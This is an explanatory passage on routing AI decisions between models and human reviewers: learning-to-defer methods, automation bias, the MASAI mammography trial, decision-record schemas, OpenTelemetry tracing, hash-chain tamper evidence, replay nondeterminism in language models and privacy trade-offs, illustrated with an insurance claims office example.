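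The launch of GPT-5 went badly. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model and that many critics blamed the router for disappointing answers. The Decoder reported that some people suspected OpenAI of using the router to send expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI later let users see which model had written an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button.

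In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a second kind of routing, based on risk. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system might switch to a reasoning model when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. It decided this message by message. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked, but a user who didn't ask could miss the switch.

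OpenAI then scaled back the original router. On December 11, 2025, it stopped automatically switching users of its free and cheapest paid plans to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The change affected hundreds of millions of people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show that automatic switching became an option in a settings menu for paying users in March.

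Users could still miss a switch after that. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* explains that the "Instant" setting could pass complex requests to the reasoning model, and that ChatGPT might not show this if the reasoning was brief. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes a later update that gave individual subscribers on the paid Plus and Pro plans one model for both quick answers and deeper reasoning. OpenAI had planned such a merger when it launched GPT-5. According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-6 Sol, "Instant" on those plans no longer switches to a higher level of reasoning for complex requests, even if the user asks ChatGPT to think harder, but ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety.

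So these subscribers can again decide whether a question is hard enough to need a different model, but OpenAI still decides when to switch models because of risk. OpenAI also continued to route by cost into 2026. In March and April, it introduced two smaller models that take over when users reach their limits, and neither appears in the model menu.

ChatGPT uses confidence in one feature, "Fast answers", which OpenAI launched in April 2026 for common factual questions. If ChatGPT has what OpenAI calls a "high-confidence answer ready", it gives that answer without consulting the user's past chats or stored memories. Users can turn the feature off. The announcement doesn't give the confidence threshold or the error rate of the fast answers, so users can't judge whether the threshold suits their own tolerance for wrong answers.

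## When cases are passed to people

The claims office example has so far assumed that reviewers are always right, which kept the arithmetic simple. But deferring a case only helps if the person who receives it decides it better than the system would have. In *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one*, Tiffany Xingyu Wang (2026) draws on nearly a hundred conversations with people who deploy AI to argue that human judgement is what makes regulation work in practice, but she gives no figures for how often that judgement is correct.

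If reviewers get a share q of cases wrong, a review costs R + qE on average, where R is the price of the review and E is the cost of an error. Here R is $12 and E is $100. The system is right on 82% of claims in the middle band, so automation costs $18 a claim there. Review costs $17 a claim if reviewers err on 5% of claims. If they err on 10%, it costs $22, and the office should let the system decide. The two options cost the same when reviewers err on 6% of claims.

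With perfect reviewers, sending the whole middle band to people saves $18,000 a month. If reviewers err on 5% of claims, the saving falls to $3,000, and at 10% the office loses $12,000. In the lowest band, where automation costs $40 a claim, review saves money until reviewers err on 28% of claims. But people may find those claims hard too, since a reviewer also has to decide without the plumber's report if it is missing.

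### Learning when a person will do better

Chow's rule uses only the machine's chance of being right. Learning to defer also estimates the person's chance of being right on the same case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions: a classifier h, which predicts the answer, and a rejector r, which decides who answers. If r(x) = 0 the classifier decides case x, and if r(x) = 1 the expert does. The aim is to minimise the error rate of the pair:

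L(h, r) = average of [ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here y is the true answer, m is the expert's answer, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The classifier's mistakes count only on the cases it keeps, and the expert's only on the cases passed on. The best possible rule is to defer when

Pr(expert is right | x) ≥ Pr(classifier's best answer is right | x)

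If deferring carried no penalty, each claim should go to whichever of the system and the reviewer is more likely to be right. The system should keep a claim if it has a 60% chance of being right and the reviewer has a 55% chance, but pass the claim on if those chances are 95% and 99%. If every deferral carries the same fixed penalty, whoever receives it, the objective reduces to Chow's.

The objective is hard to minimise directly because each case counts as either 0 or 1. Mozannar and Sontag therefore give the model an extra output for "defer". They train it with the usual logarithmic loss on the true answer, and add the same kind of loss on "defer" whenever the expert was right. They prove that this training produces the best rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The method needs a record of the expert's past decisions and the true answers for those cases.

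A simpler method is to train the classifier alone, train a second model to predict how likely the expert is to be right, and compare that probability with the classifier's confidence in each case. But the classifier then never adapts to the expert. Suppose reviewers are perfect on car claims, which are most of the caseload, and the classifier is too simple to learn both car and water damage claims. If it is trained alone, it will fit both poorly. Training it together with the rejector means it can specialise in water damage, leaving car claims to the reviewers.

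The gains from joint training depend on the amount of training data. On a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, using simulated experts, joint training beat the simpler method by about one percentage point on average. With only 2,000 training images and one of those experts, it scored 70.1% against 62.3%. Mozannar and Sontag also simulated an expert from the answers of human annotators, who were right 95.2% of the time. With this expert, joint training reached 96.3% and the simpler method 95.1%, no better than the expert alone. The jointly trained system sent almost half the images to the expert, compared with about a fifth for the simpler method.

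Deferral can also make a system less fair than either of its parts. In a test on tweets, the rate at which the classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets was 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. This gap was 0.03 for the simulated expert, but it grew to 0.449 when the simpler method combined the two. An office that checks its model and its reviewers separately could miss this, so it should also compare error rates across customer groups for the whole process.

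### Several reviewers, limited time

Most offices have several reviewers, and none of them has unlimited time. If one of them is better than everybody else at everything, a rule that ignores time will send that person every case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, mostly from the fraud detection company Feedzai, deal with this in three steps:

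1. Train a classifier to estimate the right answer for each case.
2. Train one model of the whole team, which estimates each reviewer's chance of being right on a given case. It needs only one reviewer's decision per past case, whereas earlier methods for teams needed every reviewer to decide every training case.
3. Give a solver the costs of each kind of error and the number of cases each reviewer can take. It finds the assignment with the lowest expected cost.

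The method applies the limits only at the third step, so a manager can change them when someone is ill without retraining anything. In fraud detection scenarios with teams of nine analysts, it cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

Alves and colleagues argue against training the classifier and rejector together. A classifier trained to leave car claims to specialists will do badly if the specialists are away and it has to decide those claims itself. Training the two separately seems better for an office where holidays and storms change the staffing and workload, even if joint training does better on a fixed test.

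Limited time also changes which claims reviewers should get first. Suppose the office's reviewers err on 15% of claims in the lowest band, where files are often incomplete, but on only 5% of the water damage claims in the middle band. The system is right on 60% of the lowest-band claims and 64% of the water damage claims. Review then saves $13 a claim in the lowest band (40 − 12 − 15) and $19 on water damage (36 − 12 − 5). If the reviewers can take only 1,000 claims, they should get the water damage claims. A confidence threshold would instead send them the lowest band, because the system scores those claims at 0.65 and the water damage claims at 0.90.

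Researchers have since extended the theory. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with a changing set of experts, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites versions that consult several experts on one case or control how work is spread among them. There is less evidence that these methods work. The nine fraud analysts were simulated, as were the experts in most of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, because few public datasets contain several people's decisions on the same cases. The simulations leave out fatigue and the influence of the machine's recommendation on reviewers.

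### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence from live use comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could select which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading.

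In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each examination scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The program also marked suspicious areas on images scored 8 or higher, but the marks were hidden at first, and the radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading.

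*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, took two more years of follow-up. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported that rate in January 2026.

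| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that the AI group's rate was at most 20% higher, and the result meets that test. It doesn't show that interval cancers fell, since the 95% interval includes 1.

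Transpara's risk score ranks images by how suspicious they look, not by how confident the software is. A score of 1 would go with high confidence that there is no cancer, but a score of 10 doesn't mean high confidence that there is one. Even if all 338 cancers had been among the 3,800 women with a score of 10, more than nine in ten of those women would have had no cancer found. Under the MASAI rule, the images most likely to show cancer therefore got extra attention, but these may not be the images the software was most likely to get wrong.

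The trial's transferable finding is that a fixed rule based on a machine's score can move human effort to the cases that need it, in real clinics, without making the measured results worse. A radiologist read every image, so the trial provides no evidence for letting a machine decide alone, as the claims office does for its whole top band, which is 60% of its claims. The trial also can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks, and it covered only one country's programme and one AI product. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer either.

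As with confidence scores, a software update can change what a risk score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one program on Norwegian data. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. A clinic that updates its software would need to recheck which images should go to a second reader.

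### Advice and the people who get it

MASAI's radiologists were specialists, and most read over 5,000 examinations a year. They often disagreed with the software. Their instructions were to recall every woman it placed in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Other studies of people working with AI are less encouraging.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

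The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI alone was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same design:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

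Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine, although the experiments didn't test this directly. If so, reviewers at the claims office who are right on 95% of claims can probably make good use of the system's recommendation. If they were right on only 75% of the middle band, the recommendation might improve their decisions but still leave them less accurate than the system, which is right on 82%.

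Showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, and neither did showing an explanation. This casts some doubt on the idea that an accurate confidence score will help the person who receives the case. However, most of the experiments gave people advice on every case, and very few divided the work between person and machine in advance. They are therefore better evidence of how reviewers handle a case that comes with a recommendation than of whether the right cases were deferred.

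Much of the trouble comes from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Experiments have found both in mammography. Sánchez describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the share for inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. In another, ten British screening readers had a median sensitivity of 71% on certain cancers when they worked alone, and 39% when they used an AI that had missed those cancers.

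These figures probably overstate what happens in ordinary work. In the first experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than in a clinical product, and no patient depended on the answers. The second used few readers and a set of images chosen to contain many AI errors. But the claims office's middle band has an error rate of 18%, and deferral concentrates the system's mistakes in the files that reviewers see, so the experiments may be closer to a deferral queue than to a screening clinic.

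Training does not reliably prevent people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received suggestions with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received suggestions without them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. In another experiment, physicians who received the same wrong advice did about equally badly whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert, so a colleague's note on the file could have a similar effect.

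People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial with 50 physicians, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on difficult diagnostic cases. Physicians who could consult it scored 76%, against 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the trial didn't establish why its advice made so little difference.

### When review becomes a formality

A reviewer who accepts every recommendation has the system's error rate. In the middle band, a review then costs $12 + $18 = $30, compared with $18 for letting the system decide, and the office pays the extra $12 for a signature. It takes much less than that to make review a bad bargain. Suppose reviewers err on 5% of the claims they actually examine but accept the recommendation unread on a share s of them. Their overall error rate is

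0.05(1 − s) + 0.18s

which passes the break-even point of 6% when s is about 0.08. If reviewers wave through more than one claim in thirteen, the office would do better to automate the band.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work. Overruling the AI probably takes extra work in many claims systems too, since agreeing takes one click and overruling requires a written reason.

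The effect of a long queue is less certain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that human control becomes rubber-stamping as the number of cases rises. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that earlier research on time pressure has produced conflicting results, perhaps because the effect depends on the task. Nobody can tell the claims office how long the queue can get before its reviewers stop reading the files, so the office has to measure this itself.

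Once an audit has established the system's accuracy, comparing its error rate with how often reviewers overrule it can show, without new labels, that they are missing errors. In the middle band the system is wrong on 18% of claims. If reviewers overrule it on only 2%, at least 16% of the final decisions are still wrong. Sánchez proposes tracking override rates in medicine but notes that nobody has yet validated them as a safety measure. A low rate is informative only if the error rate is known, because reviewers should rarely overrule a system that is rarely wrong. A high rate does not by itself show that reviewers are catching errors, since they may be overruling correct decisions.

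### Blind reading, test cases and staffing

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to have the reviewer decide first. The office would send the file without the system's decision or score, record the reviewer's decision, and only then show the recommendation. If the two differ, the reviewer can change the decision and give a reason. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. The AI acted as a third reader and could send an examination to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

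MASAI was only partly blind because its designers wanted the visible risk score to make radiologists more alert on high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. This influence helps when the score is accurate. But if the office shows its reviewers a score of 0.90 for claims that are right 82% of the time, it will push them towards agreeing too often.

Recording both decisions also lets the office measure the bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the usual measure, which counts how often someone with a correct first judgement abandons it after seeing wrong advice. However, blind reading takes longer. Reviewing the middle band saves only $1 a claim when reviewers err on 5%, so a procedure that makes each review more than a twelfth longer would cancel the saving unless it also reduced errors.

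Seeded test cases are claims with known answers that the office mixes into the queue, some with a wrong recommendation attached. The office can see immediately whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes. The test cases have to look like real claims and be fairly rare, or reviewers will start looking for them. The sample size formula for an audit gives about 220 test cases to show that a true error rate of 10% is above the break-even point of 6%, and about 1,800 to show that a rate of 5% is below it. An office could collect 1,800 for a whole team over a year or two, but not for each reviewer.

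Some of the test cases should come without a recommendation, because reviewers' skill may fade. Sánchez reports on four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. This was a simple before-and-after comparison, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

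Neither remedy works if reviewers don't have time to read. Suppose the $12 pays for 15 minutes of review. The 4,000 claims in the middle and lowest bands then take 1,000 hours a month. If a storm adds 2,000 deferred claims and the staff stays the same, each claim gets 10 minutes. The office can bring in more reviewers, let customers wait, or defer fewer claims, and it should decide which before the storm. Deferring fewer is easy here because the 2,000 car claims in the middle band were already cheaper to automate than to review. Automating them frees 500 hours, enough to review the storm claims at 15 minutes each.

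## What must be recorded to reconstruct a decision

Some wrong decisions will get past the threshold and the reviewers, and the office will often learn of them from a customer. Suppose a customer complains in June that the office wrongly refused her water damage claim in March. The model had marked the claim "refuse" with a confidence of 0.90. The office used that score without adjusting it, and it was above the threshold of 0.88, so no reviewer saw the file.

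An investigator could use the office's records for three purposes:

- Replaying the decision means running the same model on the same inputs to see whether it gives the same output.
- Reconstructing it, which is what traceability allows, means establishing which data, versions, thresholds and people produced it.
- Judging the process means deciding whether it was good enough for what was at stake.

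As with the earlier fraud check, a replay only returns the same answer, here "refuse" at 0.90. A reconstruction shows that the file contained no plumber's report and that the score was 0.02 above the threshold. The investigator can learn only from an audit that the model gets just 64% of such water damage claims right, which is why a person should have read the file.

Reconstructing a decision takes more than the saved prompt and answer, which ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls a transcript. In its example, an assistant correctly answers a question about executive pay, but the employee who asked had no right to see the data. The transcript looks fine, so to find the fault an investigator also needs to know who made the request, what data the system retrieved and whether that person was allowed to use it, which safeguards were active, and which versions of the model,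 configuration and data were in use.

### The Decision Event Schema

Solozobov's Decision Event Schema sorts the contents of a decision record into six groups. The right-hand column fills them in for the refused claim.

| Group | What it holds | The refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Inputs with their sources and versions, and what triggered the decision | Claim form, photographs, policy wording version 12; online application |
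| Logic | Models and rules, their versions, and the output | Claims model 4.2: "refuse", 0.90. Routing rule version 3: automate at 0.88 or above. Final output: refuse |
| Boundary | Other systems that fed the decision or use its result | Damage-sorting model gave {burst pipe}; result goes to the letter system |
| Quality indicators | Confidence, date of last calibration, gaps in the data, risk level | 0.90; calibrated January 2025; three of four expected documents; medium risk |
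| Human override | Whether a person changed the result, and who, when and why | None |
| Time and integrity | Time, sequence number, level of detail, and codes that reveal tampering | 3 March 2026, 14:02:07 UTC; record 20,412; full detail; codes for this record and the previous one |

The quality indicators are the most helpful part of the record for judging the process. A calibration date 14 months before the decision or a missing document would make an investigator suspicious, but wouldn't prove that the decision was wrong. The record identifies the threshold only by its rule version, such as "version 3", so the office also has to keep its old rules for investigators to look up later.

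The boundary group also covers what happens when a connected system fails. If the damage-sorting model is down, for example, the claims model might stop or continue without it. Solozobov found no earlier proposal that treats these connections as a separate requirement.

If a person overrides the system, the record must include both outputs, the time, the person's identity and the reason. The record also has a field for how long the person took, which could help the office spot reviewers who approve files without reading them. Solozobov concedes, though, that a trace alone isn't enough to tell a genuine review from a ceremonial one.

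The schema seals a record when the decision is made. If the office learns in June that the claim was valid, it adds a linked record and leaves the March record unchanged.

The schema requires only ten fields, which don't include the inputs, the model or the score. It allows three levels of detail. At the lowest, a record of about 200 to 500 bytes would show that an automated system refused the claim at 14:02 and that nobody overrode it, which is not enough to reconstruct the decision. Solozobov suggests keeping more detail for decisions with high risk or low confidence, and at least the middle level for every decision by a system that the law treats as high-risk. A drawback of using low confidence as the trigger is that wrong decisions made with high confidence would get the least detailed records.

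The claims office can keep a full record of every decision. Each record takes about 5 to 20 kilobytes, so 10,000 claims a month take at most 200 megabytes. The lower levels make more sense for a payment network that makes thousands of decisions a second.

### Rules, models and agents

Solozobov compares system designs by rating how much of this record each produces without extra logging. He based the ratings on his own analysis and didn't measure any deployed system. "Hybrid" means a model combined with written rules, and "agents" means several language model agents that delegate work to each other.

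| Group | Rules only | Hybrid | Model with human review | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Logic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hidden |
| Boundary | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Quality indicators | Yes | Partly | Partly | Hidden |
| Human override | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Time and integrity | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Share rated "yes" | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

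Hybrids score higher than models with human review, even though they may involve less human oversight, because written rules leave a record of explicit thresholds and reasons for escalation. The claims office is a hybrid, and its routing rule is easy to read afterwards regardless of how the model works internally.

The exact numbers don't mean much. If "partly" counts as half, they become 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17, in the same order. The boundary row is also a problem because that group in the schema covers connections between systems, while Solozobov's reasons for these ratings are mostly about whether someone can tell where one decision ends and another begins. Leaving the row out gives 0.80, 0.40, 0.20 and 0, which is still the same order.

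A low score also doesn't mean that a good record is impossible. Solozobov's schema paper, which allows for added logging, rates a system that relies purely on machine learning as able to fill most of the groups. Agents are harder, and he identifies three breaks that ordinary logging doesn't repair:

- Decision diffusion: there is no single decision to record. One agent may split a claim into tasks, a second reads the policy, a third checks the invoice, and the refusal emerges from all of their work.
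- Evidence fragmentation: each agent keeps its own log in its own format, and may discard its instructions when the task ends. Without a shared identifier, nobody can tell which entries belong to the same claim.
- Responsibility ambiguity: the first agent has authority over the task but sees little of how the others reached their results. The others control those results but lack the wider context.

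He proposes that every agent record the task it received, the limits on its authority, the work it delegated and the result, with identifiers that link these records. He estimates that this would raise four of the six groups to "partly" at best. It also requires every supplier to cooperate, and an office can't force the provider of a commercial model to record what happens inside it.

### Spans, versions and provenance

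Engineers already have tools for linking records in this way. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, gives each request a trace identifier and divides the work into spans. A span is one timed step. It has its own identifier, the identifier of the step that started it, and labels describing what happened. If an agent handled the refused claim, the trace might look like this:

1. Span A: handle the claim.
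2. Span B, started by A: search for the policy, with the document found and its version.
3. Span C, started by A: call the language model, with the model's name and the prompt version.
4. Span D, started by A: look up the weather on the day of the damage, with the tool's reply.

According to *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI make each agent run, model call and tool call a span. An investigator who doubts a weather report, for example, can go straight to the span that recorded it, and the nesting of spans shows which larger task it belonged to. But the five agents in the paper's system write separate logs, so anyone following a request has to join them. Passing the trace identifier with each message would solve this, and *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026)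 describes a tool that can pass it.

In that tool, storing a preview or fingerprint of the text sent to the model is optional, so an investigator can have a well-formed trace and still be unable to establish what the model read. For a language model, the office needs the full prompt, including the retrieved documents as they were in March. If it saved only a link to the policy and then revised the wording in May, the link will open the wrong text in June. It also needs the exact model version, because a provider may update a model without changing its public name.

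Even detailed spans can miss the cause of an error. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an outdated item in an agent's memory that enters at step 3 and causes a failure at step 18. Ordinary spans don't record how old a remembered fact is.

A provenance graph helps with finding everything that depended on a particular item. PROV, a format from the web standards body W3C, links data, activities, and the people or programs responsible for them. The March refusal would link to the decision run that generated it, and the run would link to the policy wording and photographs it used. If the office finds a mistake in version 12 of the policy wording, it can trace the links from that version to every claim that used it. PROV has no standard place for confidence or human overrides, so it complements a decision record but doesn't replace one.

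### Traccia, and what tracing costs

Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, describe a platform that turns OpenTelemetry traces into evidence for compliance. In their July paper, they follow an invented loan assistant through it:

1. The lender registers the assistant as high-risk.
2. One check blocks attempts to manipulate the model, and another removes personal details from the request.
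3. The model makes its recommendation, and Traccia adds the model's name, the response time, and digital fingerprints of the input and output.
4. A person reviews the trace, and the platform packages the review with the technical records.

The paper reports no test of how much Traccia slows a system down or how many steps it fails to capture. By default the software limits nesting to ten levels, so a long chain of delegation might leave gaps in the record. Naik and colleagues also compare Traccia favourably with eight other platforms, but they work for the vendor and compare only lists of features.

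Other work suggests that tracing adds little delay. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026), OpenTelemetry tracing added 0.1% to request time. Storage was a bigger burden, since traces averaged 4.6 megabytes and the largest exceeded 27. At the average size, the claims office would collect 46 gigabytes a month, at least 230 times as much as with full decision records, though an office of this size could still afford to store it.

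There is less evidence about completeness. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, tested a recording system on 500 decisions by a simulated warehouse robot and reports that 98.1% were fully reconstructable, meaning that the log contained the action, the alternatives and a reason. But the paper also reports 23 incomplete records, which would make the figure 95.4%. Temel set the simulation to cut the reason short in 2% of cases and to leave out what would have changed the robot's choice in 2.5%, so about 22 incomplete records were expected. The result mostly reflects those settings, and a real robot might produce far more or far fewer incomplete records.

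### Detecting a changed record

The office has an obvious motive to tidy up a record after a complaint. Tamper evidence makes such changes visible. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same code. A hash chain uses these codes to tie each record to the one before it:

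1. Compute the hash of the first record.
2. Put that hash into the second record, then hash the second record as a whole.
3. Continue in the same way, so that hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁).
4. To check the log, recompute every hash from the beginning.

If someone changes the plumber's report from "missing" to "present" in record 20,412, the record's hash no longer matches the one stored in record 20,413. But someone who controls the whole log can hide the change by recomputing that hash and all the later ones.

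An outside timestamp closes this gap. Each night the office sends its latest hash to an independent party, which signs it with the date and keeps a copy. Rewriting a March record in June would produce a hash that doesn't match the signed one. Some of the systems Solozobov reviews use an outside notary for this or publish their hashes on a public blockchain. A timestamp protects only records that existed when it was signed, so anyone who tampers with today's records before tonight's signature may not be caught.

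A Merkle tree makes it cheaper to check a single record. The office hashes its records, then hashes those codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one code, the root, is left. With four records, the root is

H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

To prove that record 3 belongs to the tree, the office provides h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). Anyone can combine these with the hash of record 3 and check whether the result matches the signed root. For a month's 10,000 claims, the proof needs at most 14 hashes. The customer with the refused claim could check her own record without seeing anybody else's.

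Speed is unlikely to be a problem here. Solozobov estimates that the slowest hash chain in his review could handle at least three full records a second, enough to process a month's claims in under an hour. He extrapolated that figure from other people's benchmarks and hasn't tested the schema itself.

These methods show that nobody changed a record after the office sealed it, but not that the record was accurate. If the software misread the date on an invoice, the chain will preserve the wrong date. The methods also don't detect decisions that never reached the log, because those decisions leave no broken hash. The office can look for missing records by comparing the log with an independent count, such as the number of decision letters it sent.

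It also matters who can replace the hash. Traccia exports its evidence as a file with an integrity hash, but the check will still pass if someone edits the file and replaces the hash.

### Why a replay may give a different answer

Rerunning a written rule or a simple classifier usually gives the same result. A language model is less likely to repeat its output, even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable next token.

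Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics chips keep more digits than this, but a language model does a vast number of such sums.

Rounding alone wouldn't make the results vary if the order of the additions stayed the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave identical results. But a server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the chip divides up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. This changes the order, so an answer can depend on how busy the server was.

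These differences rarely change the next token, but a single change can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests alone and then on a busy server. The two answers usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most had almost no tokens in common at the same positions. In a test for LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), one prompt produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials. Small differences can also affect routing, since a score of 0.8801 in one run and 0.8799 in the next would fall on opposite sides of the office's threshold.

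The most direct fix is to make the chip add in the same order whatever the batch size. In the LMSYS tests, this reduced the 18 outputs to one, but it slowed the model by an average of 34%. An earlier version by Thinking Machines Lab had slowed it by 61.5%. The fix can also slow other users' requests. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, Gond and colleagues measured a drop in the whole server's output from 931 to 415 tokens a second. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes custom software with the fixed order built in and calls the overhead minimal.

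Gond and colleagues propose a method with less overhead. The server generates tokens in the usual fast way, then rechecks a block of them in a fixed order before releasing them. If a token differs, the server resumes from the last one that matched. More than half of requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need repeatability can skip the check. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to fixed sizes, which gave 15% to 324% more output than making the whole system independent of batch size.

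Even so, replay is not yet a dependable test of a record. *Vosti* (2026) found small numerical mismatches in the repeatable modes of two widely used programs, including SGLang, which LMSYS tested. The two findings are compatible, since tiny differences in the model's internal numbers need not change the text. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) adds that two programs can each be perfectly repeatable and still disagree. An auditor who reruns the March claim on different equipment may therefore get "pay" even if nobody falsified the record.

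An office that buys access to a commercial model usually can't control how the provider's servers run the calculations, so it may not be able to regenerate an earlier output or score. It should store the output and score it received when the decision was made.

### Full records and privacy

The record that helps the customer with her complaint also contains photographs of her home, details of her finances and perhaps of her health. Keeping complete records on everyone makes investigations easier, but it also means a data leak would do much more harm.

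Solozobov's schema stores personal inputs as hashes and replaces reviewers' names with pseudonyms by default. A hash lets an investigator confirm that a photograph the customer provides is the one the model received, but nobody can recover the photograph from the hash. If no copy survives, the investigator can't reconstruct that part of the decision. Hashes also give little protection to facts with few possible values. There are fewer than 40,000 possible dates of birth in the past century, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second to find the one that matches. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this.

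Data protection law may entitle the customer to have her details erased, but removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain. The usual solution is to keep personal data in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain. The office can also encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy that key on request. Both methods keep the chain intact, but once the data or key is destroyed, nobody can reconstruct the decision in full.

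Redaction removes personal details before they enter the log. Traccia can recognise patterns such as email addresses and replace them with a marker. In the loan example, the model also receives the redacted text, so the log still matches the model's input. But a pattern for email addresses won't match a sentence about a neighbour's illness, and a broader filter might remove the detail that led to a refusal.

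Tiered retention limits how long the full record exists. Temel calculates that 100,000 robots making ten decisions a second would generate over 30 petabytes of records in six months. He proposes keeping full records of all decisions for 24 hours, then full records of flagged decisions and summaries of the rest. This suits collisions, which people notice immediately, but not the claims customer's case. Nobody flagged her refusal in March, so by June only a summary would be left.

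Different parts of a record may also expire at different times. Traccia deletes raw traces on a schedule set by the customer's billing plan but keeps human reviews in a separate database, so an approval can remain after the trace that the reviewer approved has been deleted. The claims office would do better to keep the whole record until the complaints period and any longer period required by law have ended, and only then delete the personal details.

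## Whether a record explains the decision

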